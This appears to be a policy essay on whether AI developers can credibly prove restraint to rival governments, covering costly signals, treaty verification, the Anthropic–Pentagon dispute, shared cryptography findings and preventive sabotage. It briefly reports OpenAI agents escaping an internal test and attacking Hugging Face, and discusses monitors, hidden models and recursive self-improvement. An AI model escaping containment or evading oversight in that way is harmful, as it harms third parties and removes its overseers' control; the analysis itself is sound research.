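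Some safety techniques do improve performance. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give more of the answers they prefer. They also note that safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, allowed Anthropic to sell a stronger model to the public. The same applies to military use. Hickey expected little military benefit from civilian AI in 2024 because the models were too unreliable.

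The strength of this objection depends on what the rival fears. Suppose the rival puts the chance of serious harm from an accident with the developer's AI at 0.15 and from deliberate use at 0.10. If these are separate cases, q is their sum, 0.25. Better control cuts the accident risk to 0.05. If it also makes the AI so useful to the armed forces that the risk from deliberate use rises to 0.25, q rises to 0.30 and the rival has more reason to attack. If the risk from deliberate use rises only to 0.12, q falls to 0.17, which is below the earlier threshold of 0.2, so the rival does not attack.

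Accidents are part of the danger. The attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI failed to contain its agents, and better control would have prevented it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments apparently valued firmer human control on the other side.

The objection is weakest against measures that remove a capability, because a model that never learned virology gives poor advice on biological weapons even if it follows every order. The objection is strongest against work that makes a highly capable model follow orders reliably. A rival could mistake that work for preparation for war, or correctly recognise it as such.

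The table compares the main measures. The last column is about a rival government that mainly fears the developer's own state, and the ratings there are inferences from the evidence above.

| Safety measure | Is it separable from capability? | Can a rival see it? | Does it reassure the rival? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering training data | Mostly for specialised knowledge, poorly for general skills | Only partly, by testing a model it can use | Somewhat, because reversing it takes retraining |
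| Unlearning | Poorly, since much of the knowledge remains | Only partly, and tests may miss hidden knowledge | Very little |
| Removable modules | Well in models of up to 5 billion parameters, if the skills do not overlap | It can test a public model, but can't tell whether the developer kept the module | Only if the developer destroys every copy |
| Filters and trained refusals | Yes, since the developer can add or lift them without rebuilding the model | Yes, in a public model | Very little, because the breakout time is so short |
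| Training for reliability and obedience | Poorly, because it also makes the model more useful | Partly, from the model's behaviour | About accidents, but it may increase fear of deliberate use |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Partly, because some testing techniques also improve models | Only the results that the developer shares | Somewhat, if the rival trusts the results and they show little danger |
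| Verification tools and shared protocols | Mostly | Yes, if it helps to develop them | Indirectly, by making other promises easier to check |

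## How could a developer prove that it is holding back?

A developer can announce that it is withholding a capability even if it secretly plans to use it. Political scientists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A rival has better reason to believe a *costly signal*, an act that a party with hostile aims would not imitate because it would lose too much by doing so.

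Patell and Guest apply this idea to a promise by the United States government not to use AI to threaten other states' survival. A company's promise is different because it usually covers particular capabilities, and a company cannot make promises for its country's armed forces. In both cases, though, a rival has to judge today how the other side will behave later, when breaking the promise may be far more tempting. Much of the reasoning therefore applies to companies too, although Patell and Guest aim most of their proposals at the government.

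### Four kinds of costly signal

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. When a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a *sunk cost*, because the money is gone whatever happens next. Running the base for decades is an *instalment cost*, which the country pays later, again whatever happens. A leader who publicly promises to defend the ally has *tied hands*, since breaking the promise would damage the leader's reputation. A *reducible cost* is one that the sender pays now but can offset later by keeping its word. Bomb shelters, for example, cost money up front but reduce a country's losses if it carries out a threat to fight.

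CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The examples in this table adapt ideas from there and from Patell and Guest to a developer that withholds a capability:

| Signal | When the developer pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building facilities where outsiders can test its models |
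| Instalment cost | Later | No | Paying for years of checks on its data centres |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | Making a public pledge |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Depositing assets with a third party |

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. High costs of every kind made the threat more believable, but low costs helped only if they were reducible. This is weak evidence about AI, because the participants were members of the public judging a threat of war, while a rival government would be judging a promise of restraint.

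### Why an aggressor will pay the same price

Sunk costs can make a threat believable because a determined state has more to gain from sending the signal than a bluffing one does. This reasoning doesn't apply to a promise of restraint, because an aggressive state has more to gain from sending that signal than a sincere one does.

Patell and Guest show this with a simple game. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If B waits, A gains a decisive strategic advantage. An aggressive A would gain V from using it against B, while a restrained A would gain nothing.

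Suppose that c is 10 and V is 100, and that A can persuade B to wait only by paying a sunk cost. A restrained A will pay up to 10, because it would lose that much in a war. An aggressive A will pay up to 110, because paying lets it avoid the war and collect 100 later. It will therefore match any payment a restrained A would make, so B learns nothing from it. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

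The sales that a developer loses by withholding a hacking model are weak evidence of restraint, because it would also lose them if it were saving the model for its country's intelligence agencies, which may pay well for it. A rival may also doubt that withholding costs the developer anything. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, for example, describes Anthropic's restraint as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position.

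### Making a promise expensive to break

Tied hands and reducible costs work better because the sender loses the money or reputation only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is m, an aggressive A gains V − m by using its advantage and nothing by leaving it unused, so it keeps its promise if m is at least V, which is 100 in the example. Restrained and aggressive states will then both make the promise and keep it, so B can wait without knowing which kind it faces.

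Tied hands can also expose an aggressor in one case. An aggressive A may fear that B will catch up if A leaves its advantage unused, and so may prefer an immediate war. If A expects to lose at least 10 by holding back and the penalty is at least 110, it will refuse to make the promise, and B will know that A is aggressive.

A penalty that large is hard to find, because it has to hurt a sender that has become much more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy if their own country benefits. Foreign disapproval matters less to a state that no one can resist, and a fine that looks enormous today may be trivial after AI has made the country much richer. Penalties might also stop mattering to a company that gains a large enough lead in AI.

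As a reducible cost, Patell and Guest suggest *escrow*, in which the United States deposits assets with a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its word. If the third party returns them on a fixed date, an aggressor can wait until then. One solution is to keep many AI chips permanently in a country that the United States does not control, and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a violation. A company could do the same, but it would have to trust the host with any model it ran there. And a state with a decisive advantage might take its deposit back by force.

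A penalty could also take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An equivalent for AI might cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected that their owner had struck first, but an enemy would then have a strong incentive to fool the sensors.

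Even a sincere promise can fail if intentions change. Elections bring in new leaders, and the prospect of dominance may tempt the existing ones. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*. Suppose B is certain that A is restrained today, but sees a probability p that A will turn aggressive by the time it has its advantage, and that no penalty will then stop it. If B would lose L, it waits only if

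p ≤ c / L

With a cost of 10 and a loss of 100, B attacks if it thinks the chance of such a change is above 10%. This applies the earlier rule for the rival's choice to an attack that always works.

Companies also change their minds. According to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Anthropic has rewritten a central safety commitment under competitive pressure. Regular contact helps a little, because it gives the rival fresh evidence of the other side's aims. A developer could provide similar evidence by inviting outsiders to test its models every few months.

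### Making the feared use impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would need no penalty, because the developer would be unable to do what the rival fears. The guarantee could cover a model's capabilities, so that it cannot design a devastating cyberattack, for instance. Or it could cover the model's *propensities*, so that it refuses to design one even when its owner orders it to.

A developer could work towards a guarantee about propensities by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its *model specification*, the document that sets out how it wants a model to behave. Patell and Guest think this would send a useful signal even if people could get around the rule fairly easily. The signal would be stronger if the developer changed the document publicly and limited access to any version of the model without the rule.

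Turning the signal into a guarantee is much harder, because developers do not know how to make a model refuse reliably. Refusals are also easy to undo, so the rival would need evidence that the model refused when tested and that nobody has altered it since.

Another problem is that an AI could refuse to design weapons but still discover a material or sensor that engineers later use in one. Preventing this would mean blocking a great deal of useful research.

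AI models also help build their successors, which might not carry the same guarantee. In principle, each model could refuse to work on a successor that lacks it. But developers might then struggle to correct a model whose goals turned out to be harmful, and someone could use the same method to lock in malicious rules.

Narrow guarantees are more realistic than broad ones. Patell and Guest discuss *active shields*, weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A missile that disables itself on entering another country's airspace only needs to detect its location. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack is harder to build, because it must detect whether an attack has really happened and both sides would try to fool it. Similarly, a developer should find it easier to prove how much computing power it used in a training run than to prove that its model will never help an aggressor.

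### Proving a negative

A guarantee reassures a rival only if the rival can check it. Patell and Guest draw on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) to split the guarantee into two claims that the rival has to believe. The first is that the advanced models it knows about either lack the feared capability or will not use it. The second is that there are no advanced models it does not know about.

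The developer is holding back only if both claims are true. Suppose the rival is 90% sure of the claim about known models and 60% sure that there are no unknown ones. If these judgements are independent, its trust in the restraint is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. In the earlier example, where an attack cost 10, the rival attacked unless its trust was above two-thirds. Even perfect tests of the known models would raise its trust only to 60%, so it would still attack.

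A developer can do the most to prove restraint with models that outsiders know exist. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page document on Claude Mythos Preview while withholding the model. But apart from the few testers with access, outsiders had to take the company's word for the document's claims. Rivals also learned from it that a dangerous capability existed.

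Searching for unknown models is a job for intelligence services and inspectors. They can study satellite images, suppliers' records and news reports, then inspect suspicious sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests tracking the money spent on an expensive secret project and the movements of the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising methods, including a group aimed at covert projects.

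A determined government could try to avoid detection by spreading its training across many small sites. It could also put a data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) investigates this possibility, but it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater data centre large enough to train a leading model.

Technical monitoring works mainly where both sides know about the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI computers, so that both sides could check it later. Special chips could also report training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests matching every public model to a reported run, which would show that no public model came from a secret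 run. This does not work for a withheld model, because outsiders have no model to match. The chips also provide no information about data centres that do not use them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it might take to rule out secret projects. Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a search for the world's existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, so their treaty is stricter than a check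 on one withheld capability would have to be. But any search for unknown models has to cover a whole country, and a company can only give inspectors access to its own buildings.

### Inspectors can also spy

A developer that opened its buildings to inspectors would reveal much more than whether it had kept its promise. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency for the monitoring state to catch cheating, but not so much that what it learns tempts it to attack or build up its own forces.

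In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the watched state keeps the agreement if

(a + d × (1 − a)) × S ≥ a × W − e

Here a is the chance that a secret programme succeeds quickly, and d is the chance that monitors detect it if it doesn't. S is the reward for keeping the agreement, W is the value of the new weapon to the cheat, and e is the programme's cost. With invented values of 0.2 for a, 30 for S, 100 for W and 2 for e, monitors need at least a 50% chance of detection. Suppose inspections thorough enough to raise that chance above 70% would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack. Any chance of detection between 50% and 70% then supports an agreement. If the programme is faster and a rises to 0.3, the minimum rises to about 90%, which is above the 70% limit, so no agreement is possible. A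 capability that a developer can unlock in an hour would be even harder to monitor.

If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always find an agreement, and the monitoring would not have to be perfect.

Iraq shows what can happen to a state that holds back but is afraid to prove it. By 1996 Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to the palaces where Saddam lived and to the security office that had hidden the programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of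 2003.

An AI developer might refuse inspectors for innocent reasons too. The data centre that holds a withheld model may also hold trade secrets or run military work. Or the developer may want to hide that it is weaker than people think. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows a way to verify limits without exposing other secrets. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed inspecting just one missile factory, with a sensor that revealed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but nothing about how other missiles worked. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.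 A similar device for AI might confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better monitoring technology should make such arrangements easier, but Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that it can also narrow the room for agreement. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but don't have to stop them. To check the declarations, monitors might want to know how many chips the other side has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. AI could combine this information with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use to work out a laboratory's schedule, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. The inspected side also has to worry about what future AI could learn from the data it hands over now.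 *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warned that the information states use to monitor an agreement can also have adverse uses.

The fear of spying can start a feedback loop. The inspected side restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

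Coe and Vaynman's study includes a more encouraging example of monitoring technology. A few years after the failed missile freeze of 1964, similar talks succeeded because satellites had made it easier to count missiles without inspectors. Better monitoring therefore seems most helpful when a state can do it without the other side's cooperation. Monitoring from outside reveals little about a withheld model, so Daley's feedback loop is a serious danger for the developers discussed here.

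Daley proposes slowing the loop with monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what they collected. The two sides should also jointly test possible ways of cheating before negotiating positions become fixed. These measures could reveal serious cheating early enough for the other side to respond, though they would not "prove the negative", in Daley's phrase. They also require both sides to want an agreement, and a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to give its rival a warning.

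### How much proof is enough?

A rival may not need proof that a developer is holding back. Patell and Guest accept that it would be very hard to reassure a government that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But real governments are likely to be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy them. Restraint then only has to reassure the rival enough that it doesn't attack. It may also not have to be permanent, since the rival may expect to catch up.

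Suppose a rival puts the probability that a decisive advantage is possible at 0.6. If it is possible, the rival sees a 0.7 chance that the United States will get it and, if so, a 0.6 chance that the United States will use it. The overall chance of disaster is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.2 from the earlier example. If a combination of modest measures lowers only the chance of use, from 0.6 to 0.45, the total falls to about 0.19 and the rival does not attack, even though it still sees almost an even chance that the United States would use its advantage.

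This makes restraint look much more achievable, but the margin is small. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons could make rivals think the weapons are coming. If the measures also raised the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States would get the advantage from 0.7 to 0.9, the total would rise back to about 0.24. Cheap, deniable sabotage also has a lower threshold. If it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.1, the original measures would have to cut the chance of use to below about 0.24.

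A developer that slows its work or never trains a dangerous capability mainly lowers the chance that its country will get the advantage, if no competitor takes its place. It has much less influence over whether its government would use such an advantage.

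## Can a company's restraint bind its own government?

A rival that fears the American government has to consider what that government can still do after an American company refuses a request. Three episodes in 2026 provide some evidence. The Pentagon cut off Anthropic for refusing two military uses of its models. A government order restricted foreign access to two other models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography but withheld the details from everyone else.

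### A company's model as a sign of state power

Rivals may not distinguish much between a company and its government. In a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao studied how the Chinese military reacted to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. Xiao gathered more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and used the synthetic control method, which combines comparison cases unaffected by an event to estimate what would have happened without it. AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in the military's publications on AI. Xiao calls the release a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. A closer reading of the texts confirmed that military writers took DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power.

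This is good evidence about rivals' perceptions but weaker evidence about whether they would attack, since the officers responded with research of their own. DeepMind was also demonstrating its capabilities, and the officers might have judged a laboratory differently if it had withheld them.

A more recent example does involve withheld models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He listed them as a danger even though their developers had restricted them to selected users, and he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

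Patell and Guest argue that it is often reasonable to treat companies as part of the state's power. A government can buy powerful AI from a fully independent company, just as it buys most of its weapons from private firms. It may also form closer ties with AI companies later. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

### What Anthropic refused

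The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began as a disagreement over contract terms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser rules than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 these rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

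In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

These limits do little to reassure a foreign government. The ban on surveillance protects only Americans. The ban on autonomous weapons matters more abroad, but Anthropic justified it largely by Claude's current unreliability, and a better model would weaken that argument. Anthropic always allowed offensive hacking, probably the use a rival had most reason to fear. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation.

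Anthropic also could not enforce the limits. They existed only in the contract, and the company could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The government's version included a monitoring tool that scored requests for risk, but the tool could not block them and Anthropic had no access to the scores. A foreign government would therefore have had to trust the Pentagon to honour a contract that Anthropic could not check.

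### How the government responded

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

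Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

Anthropic and the government never broke with each other completely. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. Anthropic had already briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview, and it later gave government partners access to the model. The district court cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, had begun deploying it. So even during the worst of the dispute,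 the government was reportedly getting the hacking skill that Anthropic withheld from the public.

### The two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, and that one of the laws covered only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael insisted afterwards that Anthropic was still a designated risk.

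On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which also covers suppliers who "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's public criticism. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that in good faith enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

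On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

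The September ruling affects refusals trained into a model, which are a stronger restraint than a contract. A military can ignore a contract that the supplier can't monitor, but a trained refusal works without monitoring. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it, so the refusal would remain unless someone with the weights trained it away. If the ruling stands, a company that builds in such a refusal gives the Pentagon legal grounds to drop the company.

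### A refusal at a cost, or a change of supplier?

Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can refuse its government and survive. It kept both restrictions, and the government did not carry out its threat to compel it. But Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court also noted reports that investors had valued the company at over $900 billion since its exclusion. That valuation might encourage other companies to refuse.

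The other reading is that the state finds another supplier. OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreements to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, lists them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Michael as saying that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible" and that the previous one had not wanted to work on the Pentagon's terms.

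OpenAI says it won restrictions similar to those Anthropic wanted. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes contract language that allows "all lawful purposes", but says the company has ruled out domestic mass surveillance and requires human responsibility for the use of force. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems OpenAI operates, so it can check whether the military breaks these restrictions. If this works as described, OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, though he was criticising a competitor. The Intercept (2026) points out that the public has no proof that the limits hold, and a foreign government presumably has none either.

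Both readings are correct, but the second matters more to a rival. The refusal bound Anthropic, but the Pentagon could still get similar technology elsewhere. In the running example, the rival puts its chance of loss at 0.25 and attacks if that is above 0.2. A company's refusal would lower the estimate to 0.2 only if the government then had at least a 20% chance of going without the capability. If four other developers could supply it and each decided independently, each would need about a two-thirds chance of refusing, because 0.67⁴ ≈ 0.2. The Pentagon found several willing suppliers within weeks.

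A company's refusal to give its government a capability matters more if nobody else has it. Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so withholding it might have delayed the government by about that long. But the government also has the most reason to compel the company when nobody else has the capability, which is when the refusal is most useful to a rival.

War would probably increase the pressure on a company to comply. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. A foreign government worries most about what the United States would do in a war, when courts seem least likely to protect a company that refuses its government's demands.

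Some people think companies should not have this power at all. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, argues that a vendor creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of essential technology. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If this view prevails, reassurance has to come from the government itself. Patell and Guest discuss measures including changes to the government's personnel, internal rules for using AI, and war powers.

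The dispute could even make a rival more worried, because the Pentagon publicly refused to accept a supplier's limit on autonomous weapons. The refusal is only weak evidence that the Pentagon plans to use them, since a military may want to keep an option it does not expect to need.

### The June export order

In June 2026 the government overrode Anthropic by demanding more restriction than the company had chosen. The government's export order against foreign nationals led Anthropic to cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers.

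The restriction eased within weeks, at least for some customers. In July Hugging Face was able to try Fable on its attack logs, and in August Anthropic began offering businesses scans by Mythos 5.

An order barring foreign nationals from using a company's models does not stop American agencies from using them. A rival that worried about criminals or terrorists abroad might welcome the order, but the order would give a rival that feared the American government no reason to feel safer.

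The two episodes together are worse for a rival than either alone, because the US government could make Anthropic withhold a model from foreigners and still have military AI itself, even if Anthropic objected.

### A secret shared with one government

The cryptography findings come closest to what a suspicious rival would expect. In their December statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

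According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the private discussions had been going on since the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a government AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all three paused. The December statement gives no sign of a pause, and endorses the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

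For months, the NSA knew about weaknesses that other governments could not examine. Breaking foreign codes is part of its job, and the companies had told it that a working attack might be within reach. From abroad, this looks a lot like the early stage of a weapon. A company that withholds a finding from the world but shares it with one government keeps it from criminals but gives that government an advantage over every other.

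Telling the government first has an innocent explanation. Nobody can patch a flaw in mathematics the way a program's maker can fix a bug, so everyone who uses the affected cryptography has to replace it, and a government is well placed to organise that. Publishing the methods immediately would have given attackers a guide before anyone had switched.

The better reply to the suspicion is that the companies and the NSA warned the public. An agency that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would have kept quiet. On 2 December the government urged organisations to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and are not affected by the weaknesses. The standards are public, so a hospital in Beijing can adopt them too. Once everyone had switched, the weaknesses would be useless against new messages, whatever the NSA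 intended. That would make the change close to a foreclosure guarantee, and the rival could switch its own systems without trusting anyone's promise.

How much the warning helps depends on whether the rival can replace its cryptography before the American government can attack it. As an invented example, suppose the government needs 18 months from first learning of the weaknesses to build a working attack, and the rival needs 30 months to finish the replacement.

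| When the rival starts to switch | Months for which the attack works on its systems |
| --- | --- |
| At once, because the warning is immediate | 12 |
| After 5 months, because the warning is delayed | 17 |
| After 18 months, when the first attack alerts it | 30 |

The warning removes much of the danger, but each month of secrecy before it leaves the rival exposed for another month. During that time, the American government could protect its own networks before the attack was ready. It also knows which algorithms are weak, so it can replace those first, while the rival has to guess or replace everything. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own switch by years, to the first half of 2027. A government with thousands of old systems and no advanced AI would probably take longer.

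Switching does not protect old messages either. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an intelligence agency could decrypt messages it had recorded years earlier. A rival would have to assume that the NSA keeps such recordings.

One early Chinese reaction was less alarmed than this reasoning would predict. The state-run Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* accepts that no one has broken a widely used algorithm and does not accuse the United States of building a weapon. It objects to dependence, arguing that if a few foreign models find most of the flaws, foreigners effectively decide when China can defend itself. It also treats the timetable for changing cryptography, and access to the best security models, as matters of national interest. It proposes that China build its own top-tier models, which is a way of racing rather than attacking. A newspaper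 article is a poor guide to what Chinese intelligence officials think, but this one suggests that the warning did not settle the question of trust.

The secrecy also makes later withholding harder to interpret. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. When an American company announces it is holding back a model, a foreign government now has to consider that the company may be acting on the NSA's orders, and that the agency may already know what the model can do.

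## Would a state sabotage an AI project that holds back?

A foreign government could try to disable the project behind a withheld model instead of guessing what the model can do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, predicted that great powers would do this to a rival close to building superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

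### Why a state would attack

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that if only one state had AI scientists better than any human, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage by developing new weapons faster than others could counter them. If that state lost control of its AI, its rivals and even its allies would be in danger too. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or go wrong.

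They think the clearest danger sign is *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then become an enormous gap in ability.

A rival could start with measures short of a physical strike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical analysis of the proposal, describes its escalation ladder, which runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. IAPS's review of the debate also lists grimmer options, such as assassinating researchers or detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics.

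Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, the rival attacks first to stop the project, so sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, but in the terms used here it is mostly preventive attack.

On this account, the standoff is stable as long as each side can see and damage the other's large AI projects, because neither then expects to win by racing. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is already roughly the case, since advanced data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and most laboratories have poor security. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post introducing the proposal, recommends keeping the standoff stable by building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see into them, and explaining in advance which provocations would lead to which responses.

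### Development is the trigger

This reasoning applies whether or not the developer sells its model. A company that keeps a finished model in-house and uses thousands of copies to develop its successor is doing what MAIM is meant to deter. Withholding the model from customers could even free computing power for that research.

Keeping a model internal does not remove the fear of accidents either. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from an internal test.

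Never training a dangerous capability should reassure a rival more, but a model may become skilled at AI research, as at hacking, without being trained for it. MIRI expects a model built to excel at programming to be better at AI research too. Developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve it considerably after the main training run. A foreign government has to make the same judgements from outside the developer.

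Capabilities other than recursive self-improvement may also provoke sabotage. MIRI notes that an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology as critical capabilities, alongside automated AI research. A model like Claude Mythos might therefore worry a rival before the model could do AI research on its own. But a hacking model gives no one lasting dominance if rivals can soon match it.

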